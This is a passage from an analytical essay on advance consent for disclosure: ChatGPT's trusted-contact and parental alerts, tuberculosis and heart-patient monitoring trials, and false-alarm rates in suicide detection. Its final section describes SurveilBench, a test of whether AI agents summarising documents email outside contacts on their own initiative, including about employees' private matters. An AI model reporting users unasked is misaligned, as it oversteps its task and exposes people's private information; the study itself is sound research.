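A user who ticks a box marked "share my health data" has authorised very little in particular. *Privacy in Context* (2010), by the American philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum, helps explain what is missing. She argues that privacy depends on information flowing appropriately, which she calls contextual integrity, and doesn't require secrecy. For example, people can tell their doctors things they would never tell their employers without losing any privacy.

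Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five features: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. Those terms might be confidentiality, a legal requirement, a sale or the subject's consent. Settings such as medicine and family life have their own norms about all five. A flow that breaks these norms is suspect, although it may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice.

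When the 74-year-old skips the diuretic, the sender is the pillbox, the subject is the user, and the information is that the lid stayed shut on one morning. These stay the same whoever hears about it. The recipient and the terms change:

| Recipient | Terms that would fit | How the same fact could go astray |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-failure nurse | The nurse keeps it confidential and uses it for treatment | The nurse mentions it to the daughter |
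| Daughter | The user chose to tell her and can stop | The clinic signs her up because she is next of kin |
| Insurer | The user agreed to one stated use, such as checking that the pillbox works | The insurer uses it to set a premium |

The nurse is the easiest case, because patients already expect a clinic to know about their medicine. Caring about the user doesn't give the daughter a right to their medical records, even if she cares far more than the nurse does. The insurer needs the most specific permission, and even that would mean less if the user would lose a discount by refusing.

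The type of information collected can also change without anyone noticing. A closed lid may mean that a user skipped a tablet, but two hundred lid openings at odd hours may suggest a failing memory, which the user never agreed to reveal. An authorisation should therefore specify whether it covers only single events or also the pattern they form.

In Nissenbaum's framework, a nurse on the night shift can read a patient's notes without fresh permission, because medicine couldn't work otherwise, and signing a consent form doesn't make every flow of information appropriate. But the framework depends on settled norms, and chatbots have hardly any. Sophie Rottenberg used ChatGPT as a therapist, but OpenAI considered it a consumer product. An explicit agreement is most useful in cases like this, where the user and the company might reasonably expect different things.

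### How OpenAI's trusted contact works

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults an advance authorisation of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, set out the steps:

1. The user names one adult in the settings and supplies an email address and, ideally, a phone number.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role. The feature does nothing unless they accept within a week.
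3. Software looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to begin.
5. Trained staff review the situation, and the company tries to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notice. It says that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.
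7. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can leave.

The fourth step is the best part of the design. The user finds out before any reviewer reads the conversation, and can tell the sister in their own words. The notice is also about as narrow as it can be and still be useful. In Nissenbaum's framework, the user has chosen the recipient and knows the subject, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared.

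But the information may reach more people than the user expects. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts who can't reach the user to consider trying another trusted person, and to call the emergency services if they think the danger is immediate. This is sensible advice, but it means that police may still come to the home of a user who picked a sister to keep them away. OpenAI encourages users to talk to their contact beforehand, and they should discuss this possibility.

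It is also unclear whether the feature is a Ulysses contract, because OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether a user can stop the notice by removing the contact straight after the warning. If they can, a user in crisis can withdraw their consent in a few taps. If they can't, the company should tell people so when they enrol, because they are agreeing to something they can't take back during a crisis.

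### People who never sign up

Users can't authorise a feature they have never heard of. Rhitu Chatterjee, who reported NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), used ChatGPT but had never been told about its trusted contact feature, and neither had an editor or several other users. Megan Lim, a producer who was new to ChatGPT, then opened an account in the phone app to see whether it told new users about the feature. The app asked her to pick a voice but didn't ask her to pick a contact. When Lim asked the voice assistant about the feature, it said that it saw no such feature and that she might be thinking of another app. It didn't confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee corrected it.

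OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice conversations. In typed ones, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects that someone is suicidal and in great distress. This is a bad time to ask, because the crisis has already begun and the contact then has up to a week to accept. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the company would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

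OpenAI described adoption as "good" but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT have named a contact.

Psychiatric advance directives have had a similar problem, and research on them suggests a remedy. Swanson, Swartz and colleagues found in *Psychiatric Advance Directives Among Public Mental Health Consumers in Five U.S. Cities* (2006) that between 4% and 13% of psychiatric outpatients had completed a directive, depending on the city, while between 66% and 77% said they would want one if somebody helped them. In a randomised trial, *Facilitated Psychiatric Advance Directives* (2006), members of the same team offered some patients a session with a trained helper. About 61% of them completed a directive or appointed someone to decide for them, compared with 3% of the other patients. Apparently, most people without a directive were open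 to the idea but needed help with the form.

Some people will still refuse, and they may be the ones in most danger. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to name someone when a chatbot suggests it. Lockman also thought that a chatbot couldn't replace a trained professional in working out whom to name. Rottenberg had a therapist, and an ordinary appointment would have been a good time to set up a contact if the feature had existed.

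Those who do want the feature seem to already know that talking helps. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose organisation runs peer support groups, held focus groups with people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. The participants wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

Advance consent can't decide every case, so its supporters need to say what should happen to people who haven't given it. A user who saw an offer to name a contact and declined has made a decision, which deserves respect unless there is serious doubt about their judgement. But silence from a user who never saw the offer is no evidence that they would want nobody told. A company could reduce the number of such users by asking every new adult user to name a contact or decline.

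### When a parent agrees instead

Teenagers can't use the trusted contact feature. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced a different system for them, in which a parent links an account to the teenager's and receives alerts about signs of acute distress. OpenAI thought that sometimes raising a false alarm was better than staying silent, a trade-off that adults make for themselves when they choose a trusted contact.

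Linking a parent's ChatGPT account to a teenager's requires consent from both. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either can send the invitation, the other has to accept it, and either can unlink later. But the two have very unequal power. A 15-year-old may have to accept as a condition of having a phone. Linking turns the alerts on by default, and only the parent can receive them. A teenager can stop the alerts by unlinking, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent.

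Mill exempted children from his principle because their judgement is still developing. Parents also have responsibilities that a friend or sister doesn't. Both are good reasons to let parents decide more, though they are weaker at 17 than at 13. ChatGPT uses a single cut-off, ending the link with the parent and stopping the alerts when it identifies the user as 18 or older. The new adult then has no contact until they choose one and that person accepts.

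The alerts to parents cover more than the adult version, including conversations that suggest disordered eating. OpenAI may also tell parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violent content. Neither version includes transcripts.

A parent who agrees to these alerts is likely to rely on them. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tested more than a dozen newly linked accounts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alerts arrived. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered any. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after linking and that much of the testing may have finished before then (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Common Sense Media answered that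 some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right about most of the accounts, a parent who links one after a frightening evening may get no alert that night.

### Old agreements and dangerous contacts

Consent can also become outdated. A user may name a partner at 30 and be divorced at 33 without having reopened the settings. The terms can change too. OpenAI's announcement in May described the trigger as talk of self-harm, while its help page now describes it as talk of suicide. If this reflects a change in practice, some early users have a narrower safeguard than the one they signed up for.

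English law sensibly limits advance refusals of medical treatment. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen that the person didn't anticipate and that would have changed their decision. A doctor can sometimes discover such circumstances by talking to the family, but software that checks only whether a contact is on file will miss them.

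Expiry dates are the simplest fix. In Pennsylvania, a mental health directive lasts two years, but if the person lacks capacity when it would run out, it stays in force until they regain it. Permissions given to an assistant could work similarly. Permission to tell a daughter about missed tablets could lapse after a year unless the user renews it, since little is lost if she stops hearing about them. Permission to contact someone about suicide should probably continue even if the user doesn't answer a reminder to renew it, because depressed people are especially likely not to answer.

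The most serious objection is that the chosen contact may be an abuser. A controlling partner can insist on being named, or stand over the user while they fill in the form, and the record will look the same as if the user had consented freely. The partner would then learn from a notice that the user is desperate and has been confiding in someone else. Leaving the transcript out of the notice helps a good deal, because the conversation may have been about the partner.

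Human review offers some further protection. If a user writes that they are afraid of the contact they named, a reviewer can see this before a notice goes out, and should be free to withhold it and direct the user to a domestic violence service. Software that sent notices automatically would have to recognise the problem without a reviewer's help. Letting users name a second contact, which ChatGPT doesn't allow, would also give the reviewer someone else to turn to.

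Leaving is also risky. According to OpenAI's guide for contacts, they may be notified of their removal, so an abusive partner may learn that the user has dropped them. The guide lists ineligibility as another possible reason for the notification, which gives the user some cover. A teenager who fears the parent on the linked account has less cover because unlinking alerts that parent. OpenAI also allows only another parent or guardian as a replacement.

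## Whether monitoring improves health

An assistant that reports on its user for the user's own good should leave the user better off. Someone whose pillbox reports missed tablets to a clinic gives up some privacy, even if they agreed to it in advance, and gets nothing in return if their health doesn't improve. Researchers have tested this kind of monitoring most often in tuberculosis, where the standard treatment takes six months of daily tablets and many people struggle to finish it. The World Health Organization endorsed directly observed therapy in 1994, and digital adherence technologies are partly an attempt to replace it with something cheaper and less tiresome.

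### From a closed lid to a home visit

Of the tools in common use, only video shows the patient swallowing. The others record something that usually happens at about the same time.

| Tool | What the patient does | What the tool records | How the record can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart pillbox | Opens the lid | The time of the opening | The patient opens it and takes nothing, or takes out several days' tablets at once |
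| Coded label | Texts a code or calls a number printed on the packaging | The text or call | The patient sends the code without taking the tablet, or takes it but has no phone credit |
| Video | Films the swallowing, or does it on a live call | The swallowing itself | The phone is flat, so a dose goes unrecorded |
| Ingestible sensor | Swallows a tablet with a sensor attached while wearing a patch | A signal from inside the body | The patch misses the signal, or the patient isn't wearing it |

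Small details of packaging affect how well a record shows that a patient took a dose. Mohamed and colleagues describe 99DOTS, a packaging system in which pushing out a tablet reveals a hidden phone number, so a patient who hasn't opened the pack doesn't know which number to call. A large Ethiopian trial instead used labels with one code for the whole week, so a patient could text the code every morning without touching the tablets.

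In the same trial, if no signal had arrived by 11 a.m., the system texted the patient a reminder. After one or two missed doses, a health worker phoned the patient or their treatment supporter, the person responsible for helping them keep to the treatment. After five in a row, a community health worker was supposed to visit the home, and after more than 14 the patient was supposed to return to directly observed therapy.

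Most trials combined reminders to the patient with reports to someone else, so even a good result wouldn't show that the reporting helped.

### The largest trials

The biggest test so far is a project called ASCENT. *Effect of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes* (Jerene, van Kalmthout and colleagues, 2025), published in The Lancet, reports four of its trials, from the Philippines, Tanzania, South Africa and Ukraine. The researchers enrolled 25,606 people with tuberculosis in 220 clusters, mostly clinics, and randomly assigned each cluster to digital monitoring or to standard care, which usually meant some form of direct observation. They counted deaths, failed treatment, patients who stopped coming, and switches to drugs for resistant tuberculosis as poor outcomes.

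The results appear in *Researchers Unveil Ground-breaking Insights on Digital Technologies in Tuberculosis Care* (2025), a summary by KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation, the Dutch organisation that led the project. An odds ratio above 1 means the monitored group did worse. The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The last column converts that range into numbers of people, assuming that 10 in 100 would have a poor outcome under standard care.

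| Country | Odds ratio for a poor outcome | 95% interval | Poor outcomes per 100 with monitoring, if 10 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.78 | 7.4 to 16.5 |
| Tanzania | 1.49 | 0.99 to 2.23 | 9.9 to 19.9 |
| South Africa | 1.19 | 0.88 to 1.60 | 8.9 to 15.1 |
| Ukraine | 1.15 | 0.83 to 1.59 | 8.4 to 15.0 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant. A small trial can easily miss a real benefit, but the lower ends of the intervals limit how large that benefit could be. Monitoring is unlikely to have cut the odds of a poor outcome by more than 12% in South Africa, 17% in Ukraine, 28% in the Philippines or 1% in Tanzania. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in any of these countries, though a modest one is still possible in most of them.

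All four estimates also point toward worse outcomes with pillboxes. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives an odds ratio of about 1.22, with an interval from roughly 1.02 to 1.46. This is a rough average across four very different health systems, so it doesn't establish that pillboxes harm people, but it makes it less likely that the trials narrowly missed a benefit.

ASCENT ran its fifth trial in Ethiopia, where it followed 3,858 people from 78 health facilities for a year, long enough to detect some relapses. About 7% of patients had a poor outcome whether they had a pillbox, labels or standard care. After adjustment, the risk was 1.0 percentage point higher with pillboxes than with standard care (interval −1.2 to 3.1) and 0.4 points higher with labels (−1.8 to 2.6). At the most favorable ends of these intervals, a clinic would have had to monitor more than 80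 people with pillboxes, or about 56 with labels, to prevent one poor outcome.

There are two reasons for caution about the Ethiopian trial. The researchers couldn't reach about a fifth of the participants at 12 months, so they estimated those outcomes statistically. When planning the trial, they had also expected 17% to 20% of patients to do badly, but only 7% did, which left less for monitoring to prevent. About half of the poor outcomes were deaths, and people with tuberculosis who die during treatment often do so in the first two months, when they may be too ill for a reminder to make much difference.

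### Fewer missed doses, same outcomes

A trial in China suggests that the tools do get people to take their tablets. Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China*, analysed 2,686 patients, who all had a smart pillbox. In some areas the box sounded a reminder each morning, and doctors reviewed its record once a month. In the others it recorded silently and the doctors couldn't see the record. The design is unusually good because it measures missed doses the same way in both groups.

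Patients with the active box missed 11% of their doses, compared with 27% for those with the silent box. But by 18 months, 16% of each group had died, dropped out, relapsed or had another poor outcome. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.40, which makes a reduction in risk of more than 27% unlikely. In a South African pillbox trial, the share of patients who took at least 80% of their doses rose from 51% to 81%, but outcomes didn't improve.

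Liu and colleagues offer several explanations. The people with silent boxes may already have been taking enough tablets to be cured, in which case the extra doses made little difference. Patients may also have opened the active box without taking anything, so that its record exaggerated the improvement. In an earlier study, members of the team had found that openings matched urine tests well, but they didn't repeat the check here.

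The most important explanation for disclosure is that doctors learned about missed doses and then did very little. Patients who missed between 20% and 50% of a month's doses were supposed to get a visit from a village doctor every week and a township doctor every two weeks. Clinics reported providing this to 82% of those who qualified, yet these patients received about 1.8 visits a month, no more than monitored patients had been getting beforehand. Only about half of those who should have moved to directly observed therapy did so. Most of the poor outcomes were patients dropping out of treatment, which a monthly review is poorly suited to preventing because a patient may have left before the doctor sees the record.

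Video gives stronger evidence that a patient swallowed a dose, and its trial results look better. Sekandi, Buregyeya and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of a Mobile Health Intervention (DOT Selfie) in Increasing Treatment Adherence*, randomised 144 patients in Kampala, Uganda, to film themselves taking each dose or to have the usual direct observation. The median patient had 100% of doses observed in the video group and 30% in the other group. Treatment was completed by 94% of the video group, compared with 86% of the other group.

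The first of these differences is less impressive than it sounds, because the two groups' doses were counted differently. Staff could count the films in the video group, but in the comparison group a dose counted only if the patient reported that somebody had watched. A patient in that group who took every tablet alone would have scored zero. The trial therefore showed that video is a much better way of observing people, but the result does not show whether they took more medicine.

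Completing treatment is a better measure, but the groups differed by six people, with 67 of 71 completing treatment with video and 61 of 71 without it. Sekandi and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, although an ordinary two-sided test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.09. The video group also received a loaned smartphone, data, a small weekly payment for sending every video, and a call from research staff within a day of missing one. Some of these may have helped more than the video monitoring did.

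The most favourable large result comes from Kenya. *Digital Health Support in Treatment for Tuberculosis* (Yoeli and colleagues, 2019) tested Keheala, a service that works on basic mobile phones. Patients received a daily text and a weekly motivational message, and confirmed on a phone menu each day that they had taken their tablets. If they didn't confirm, a support team texted and called them, and after more than two days without confirmation the team notified their clinic. According to Liu and colleagues, the service cut the risk of a poor outcome by 68% (interval 50% to 79%), entirely by keeping people from dropping out.

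The ASCENT trials would easily have detected an effect that large. Keheala had its own support team to contact people, whereas ASCENT relied on already busy clinic staff. Keheala also had more dropouts to prevent than the Ethiopian trial, where only about 1% of patients dropped out during treatment. A smaller trial in Tibet, which combined a talking pillbox with health education and personal help, also improved outcomes mainly by keeping people in treatment. Only 73% of its comparison group had a good outcome.

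Both successful programs reported on patients but also gave them a good deal of support. In Keheala, a missed confirmation quickly led to a conversation with someone whose job was to help, and the clinic heard about it only if that didn't work. The trial can't separate the effect of telling the clinic from the effect of the messages and calls, so it doesn't prove that disclosure works.

### Why two reviews disagree

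Two reviews published in 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions. Mohamed and colleagues gathered 76 studies of tuberculosis treatment. Across 34 randomised trials, monitoring had an odds ratio of 1.14 for successful treatment, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.30, where values above 1 favour monitoring. If 85 in 100 patients would have succeeded without monitoring, this ratio means one or two more would succeed with it. They rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

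*Digital adherence technology to improve medication adherence in tuberculosis patients* (Santosa, Juniarti and colleagues, 2025) pooled 19 trials and found an odds ratio of 2.85 for adherence (interval 2.14 to 3.80). It describes monitored patients as nearly three times more likely to take their medicine, which confuses odds with probability. If 65 in 100 people would otherwise have taken their tablets reliably, an odds ratio of 2.85 raises that to about 84, which is still a big improvement.

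Both figures can be right, because they mostly measure different things. The Chinese trial, which appears in both reviews, supports the larger figure if you count missed doses but shows no benefit if you count successful treatments. A tool can greatly reduce missed doses and hardly change the number of successful treatments, especially if most people were already taking enough medicine to recover.

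But "adherence" was also a loose category. For seven of their 19 trials, Santosa and colleagues counted cure, completion or treatment success as adherence. For Keheala, for instance, they used the rates of unsuccessful treatment, 4.4% against 12.8%. Elsewhere, adherence meant the share of doses confirmed. In a small American trial, an ingestible sensor confirmed 93% of doses and in-person observers confirmed 63%. As in Uganda, an unconfirmed dose may still have been swallowed.

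The comparison groups differed too. Santosa and colleagues describe their trials as testing digital tools against directly observed therapy, but in the Chinese trial, 68% of the comparison group took their tablets unsupervised and only 10% had a health worker watching. Reminders can help more when nobody else is reminding the patient. Mohamed and colleagues deliberately included studies with different kinds of comparison groups. In 11 studies, the comparison patients managed alone, while many others used some kind of observation. In 16, it was unclear what the comparison group received.

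Some of the 19 trials may also not have been randomised. Mohamed and colleagues list two of them, one from Sudan and one from the United States, as cohort studies, which don't assign the tool at random. Patients who choose to film themselves every day may well be more likely to take their tablets anyway.

People take tuberculosis drugs to get well, so the smaller figure, for health, is more useful than the figure for adherence when deciding whether to report on someone. Taking the drugs does help, and a reliable rise in doses taken would be a reason to hope for better health. But when trials have measured both and found that only recorded adherence improved, that improvement can't be treated as evidence of better health.

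Mohamed and colleagues also found that deaths were more common with monitoring in 24 randomised trials, with an odds ratio of 1.34 and an interval from 1.18 to 1.53. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis did not account for patients at the same clinic tending to have similar outcomes. Closer contact may also help clinics learn of deaths they would otherwise have recorded as patients who stopped coming. That could explain the higher number of recorded deaths, but not a rise in poor outcomes overall, which include both deaths and patients who stopped coming. Patients in monitored groups also reported more side effects, which may be a good sign, because a clinic can only treat a side effect it knows about.

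### Poor tools or poor delivery

Supporters of the ASCENT tools can reasonably argue that the trials found no benefit because the tools were not used properly. *Process Evaluation of Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Trials of Digital Adherence Technologies* (Madden, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) examined how clinics delivered them. In the four-country trials, between 55% and 74% of eligible patients in the monitored clinics ever started using one. The monitored group's results also included the patients who never did.

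Some people assigned to a device didn't use one, which must have diluted any benefit, but this can't easily explain away the results. Suppose a device prevented a third of poor outcomes among the people who used one, and those people were at the same risk as everyone else. If 10 in 100 would otherwise have done badly, the odds ratio for the whole group would have been about 0.74 in South Africa, 0.76 in Tanzania and 0.80 in Ukraine. All of these lie outside the intervals the trials reported. An effect that large could have gone unnoticed only in the Philippines, where the odds ratio would have been about 0.78. In the Ethiopian trial, nearly everyone assigned to a device used one, and the devices still made no difference.

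A more serious problem is what staff did with the information. The table shows Madden and colleagues' figures alongside the results of the four trials.

| Country | Patients who started a device | Weekdays on which staff checked the data | Home visits per 100 people with a device | Odds ratio for a poor outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 62% | 42% | 0.6 | 1.13 |
| South Africa | 74% | 52% | 8 | 1.19 |
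| Tanzania | 66% | 68% | 25 | 1.49 |
| Ukraine | 55% | 76% | 0.4 | 1.15 |

In the Philippines, the average clinic checked the data on fewer than half of weekdays, partly because it had lost tuberculosis staff to Covid. Ukraine was at war. Home visits were rare everywhere except Tanzania, which already had many community health workers. Some patients gave false addresses because they didn't want their families to find out. The response was supposed to escalate but usually stopped at a phone call, so the system hasn't had a fair test.

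Poor delivery may not fully explain the results, though. Tanzania had by far the most home visits and the highest share of doses signalled by pillbox, yet it had the least favourable odds ratio. Four countries are far too few to establish a pattern, especially when they differ in many other ways, but nothing in the table suggests that more monitoring would have worked better.

The alerts may have been part of the problem. *Engagement With Digital Adherence Technologies as Measures of Intervention Fidelity* (Alacapa, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.38 million days on which an ASCENT patient in one of the five countries was due to take a dose. The tool sent a signal on 84% of those days. Staff were supposed to look into the remaining days, about 220,000 in total.

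Staff eventually recorded about 157,000 of those silent days as doses taken, based on what patients told them. They confirmed fewer than 4,000 as missed and never explained the remaining 59,000. For every missed dose that a patient admitted to, there were about 39 silent days when the tablet had apparently been taken. Flat batteries, power cuts, poor phone coverage and forgetting to send a text can all cause silent days.

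Nearly all the alerts that staff resolved were false alarms if the patients were telling the truth, but if they weren't, staff were accepting excuses and the check was useless. Both probably happened to some extent. Alacapa and colleagues also worry that busy staff may have filled in the calendar without really asking patients. About 42% of these corrections came more than a week after the dose was due, when a patient might not remember and a health worker could do little about a missed dose.

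The record can also show a dose as taken when it wasn't. A Ukrainian clinician said of patients whose doctor kept calling, "you've already opened the smart pillbox so that the doctor doesn't bother you." Faking a dose on video is harder, but video also raises false alarms. For about a fifth of the missing videos in the Ugandan trial, patients said they had taken the tablets but had forgotten to film themselves or were too ill to.

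On the argument about delivery, monitoring can be tested fairly only if staff respond to more alerts, and sooner. But if most alerts concern people who took their tablets, staff would also make many more unnecessary calls. Monitoring that is useful only when staff follow up every alert is a poor fit for clinics where they are already overworked.

### Telling a relative, and sensing the pill itself

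The ASCENT tools mostly reported to clinics. There is little evidence that monitoring works better when it reports to a sister or friend the user has chosen, though a user might expect it to because that person has more time than clinic staff. Liu and colleagues describe a Peruvian trial in which a pillbox texted the patient if it stayed closed, and then texted a relative or supporter the patient had chosen in advance. Among patients who stuck with their assigned method, 48 of 49 succeeded with the pillbox, compared with 45 of 53 under standard care. When the researchers counted everyone assigned to the pillbox, including four who withdrew, the advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant (risk ratio 1.09, interval 0.94 to 1.27).

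A much larger trial, HeartStrong, tested the idea in heart attack survivors (Volpp and colleagues, 2017, *Effect of Electronic Reminders, Financial Incentives, and Social Support on Outcomes After Myocardial Infarction*). It assigned 1,003 Americans to receive electronic pill bottles and 506 to usual care. People with the bottles could win money in a lottery for taking their medicine. They could also name a friend or relative for the system to alert if they repeatedly missed doses.

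HeartStrong combined reminders, money and a chosen supporter, but did not clearly improve patients' health or even their adherence. Over 12 months, the two groups had almost the same rate of death or return to hospital for a vascular problem such as another heart attack or a stroke. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly such events occur, was 1.04, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.52. Pharmacy records showed that patients with the bottles had medicine available on 46% of days and the others on 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. The interval for the hazard ratio includes a reduction of up to 29%, which would be worthwhile, so HeartStrong doesn't prove that such a system can't help.

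The heart patients in HeartStrong are more like the 74-year-old who skips a diuretic than tuberculosis patients are. They often take several drugs for the rest of their lives, missing a dose doesn't endanger anyone else, and usually nobody is watching them. A clinic that wants to send an alert to the 74-year-old's daughter can't cite HeartStrong as evidence that the alert will keep the user out of hospital.

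Better sensing doesn't settle whether monitoring improves health either. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Abilify MyCite, a version of the antipsychotic aripiprazole with an ingestible sensor in each tablet. It comes about as close as any tool has to recording that a pill was swallowed, and the user can let a doctor or relatives see the record.

Yet the US label approved that year included a warning that the product's ability to improve patient compliance "has not been established." It also included advice against using the system to track doses in real time or in an emergency, because the signal might arrive late or not at all. The regulator had accepted that the sensor could detect a tablet, but the manufacturer, Otsuka, hadn't shown that detecting it would help the person who swallowed it. Proteus Digital Health, which developed the sensor, went bankrupt in 2020, and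 Otsuka bought its technology.

### Less intrusive than what?

Directly observed therapy can mean travelling to a clinic every day for months, paying the fare, losing the morning's wages and being seen there by neighbours. Monitoring tools such as pillboxes can therefore also be justified as an improvement if they produce the same health outcomes with less of this burden.

The evidence that digital monitoring brings savings and convenience is better. *Effect of Digital Medication Event Reminder and Monitor-Observed Therapy* (Manyazewal, Woldeamanuel and colleagues, 2022) compared digital pillboxes with standard direct observation in 109 Ethiopian adults. Those with pillboxes had a better quality of life and were less likely to face catastrophic costs. In a Chinese trial that Santosa and colleagues include, watching a dose took 16.5 minutes by video and 44.1 minutes in person. KNCV Tuberculosis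 Foundation also stresses savings and convenience when it presents the ASCENT results.

However, a trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that two treatments are equally good. To support this argument, researchers have to choose the largest loss they would accept and then show that the true loss is probably smaller. The ASCENT intervals don't show this very convincingly. If 10 in 100 patients would do badly under standard care, the upper end of the Tanzanian interval would mean nearly 20 doing badly with monitoring. Ethiopia's results are more reassuring, since they make an increase of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

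In an American trial reported by Santosa and colleagues, patients completed 89.8% of doses when observed by video and 87.2% when observed in person, enough to show that video was no worse by the researchers' chosen margin. This result supports offering video to patients who would otherwise need someone to watch them in person, although it concerns completed doses, not cures.

The argument also depends on what would happen without the device. A pillbox reduces surveillance for a patient who would otherwise swallow each tablet in front of a nurse, but it would have increased surveillance for most of the comparison patients in the Chinese trial, who were taking their tablets unsupervised. It would also increase surveillance of the 74-year-old, since nobody was proposing to watch them take a diuretic in person. The clinic therefore can't defend its pillbox as the less intrusive option. It would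 need evidence that the pillbox improves health, and the trials provide very little.

Daily monitoring may be more than anyone needs, and a trial in India is testing this with 1,081 tuberculosis patients. ISRCTN's *A trial comparing digital tools to help tuberculosis patients complete their treatment* (2026), an entry in a clinical trial registry, describes three groups. One calls a free number after each dose, another uses a smart pillbox, and the third calls only when collecting a new supply of tablets, about once a month. In all three groups, staff phone the patient if an expected signal is three days late and visit the patient's home if it is seven days late.

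This design is valuable because it holds the human help constant and varies how closely staff watch. Each patient also has up to three urine tests at random times, so the researchers needn't rely on lids and phone calls to know who took the drug. The trial was due to finish on 19 October 2026, and the registry entry has no results. The researchers registered it only in August, after they had finished enrolling patients, which makes it harder to check whether they changed their plans.

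With about 360 people in each group, the trial could miss a fairly important difference. If 10% of patients do badly in every group, the confidence interval for the difference between two groups will extend about four percentage points on either side of zero. But if the monthly group does as well as the others, within a margin that patients and doctors can accept, clinics will have a good reason to prefer the monthly approach, because it collects much less information about patients. Over the course of treatment, a clinic receives about six reports from a patient who calls at each refill and nearly 170 from a patient with a pillbox.

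## Whether AI systems can tell when a report is warranted

A false alarm from software that scans conversations for signs of suicide or violence is more serious than one from a pillbox. It can send the police to someone's home, rather than just prompting a phone call, as a pillbox usually does. Suicide and violence are also much rarer than missed tablets, so false alarms are hard to avoid even when the software is very accurate.

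### Rare dangers and false alarms

A hypothetical chatbot has a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are at serious risk of suicide in a given week. Software scans all users' conversations, flagging 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and leaving alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Staff then read the flagged conversations, keep 90% of the real cases and clear 95% of the false ones.

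| | People at serious risk | People not at serious risk | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
| Flagged by software | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Left after human review | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

The software wrongly flags 1% of the people who are safe, but there are 666 safe people for every person at risk, so only about one in eight of its alerts is right. Human review raises the share of correct alerts to 71%, but reviewers also wrongly clear 135 people at risk. The software misses another 150, so 285 people at risk get no help from the system.

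These accuracy rates are assumptions, not measurements of any company's system. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may not have been in serious danger, and some people in danger may have written nothing explicit. If the true share of users in serious danger were a tenth as large, only 1.3% of the software's alerts would be right, and about 20% of the alerts that passed review. The example also assumes that reviewers and software make unrelated mistakes, but they read the same words, so both could easily mistake a realistic short story for a real case.

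Better software would help mainly by wrongly flagging fewer safe people. Reducing the share of safe people it flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of its alerts that are correct from 12% to 57%, while catching every person at risk would raise it only to 13%. The easiest way to reduce false alarms that much is to flag only the most explicit messages, but the software would then miss people who only hint.

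Review on this scale would also be expensive. With 900 million users, the software in the example would flag about 10 million people a week. If staff spent five minutes reading each person's conversations, the company would need around 21,000 full-time reviewers. It would therefore have a strong incentive to flag fewer people or have software do more of the reviewing.

A 14% chance of being right was enough to justify stepping in for a user who might be suicidal, given the made-up figures in the rule for overriding. The software's unreviewed alerts fall just short of that threshold, and the reviewed ones easily exceed it. Mass violence is far rarer. If one user in a million were planning a shooting, the same software and reviewers would report about 600 harmless people for each real attacker they caught. This is a good reason to require more specific evidence before calling the police.

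### Ten models and a folder of documents

An AI agent that reports on its own initiative has to decide whether a report is warranted while doing another task, with nobody checking its decision. Jeong and colleagues tested how agents do this with SurveilBench, a set of 330 invented workplace scenarios. Each has 11 files: five containing evidence of some issue, five routine documents such as training notices, and a list of contacts inside and outside the organisation. In 27 scenarios nothing is wrong. The researchers gave agents built on ten leading models an email tool and asked them to summarise the documents. They also told the agents to act according to their values, but didn't ask them to report anything.

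The other 303 scenarios cover three kinds of issue. Some involve a danger to the public. In one, a company's home batteries have caused fires and burns, and a manager asks a chatbot to soften a message to retailers and avoid words like "fire" or "recall". According to an internal memo, the company is legally required to report the hazard. Others involve internal matters, such as an employee pasting a password into an AI tool. The rest are personal, including political activity, religion, errands during working hours and job hunting. An agent might infer that someone is job hunting from recruiters' replies and edits to a CV.

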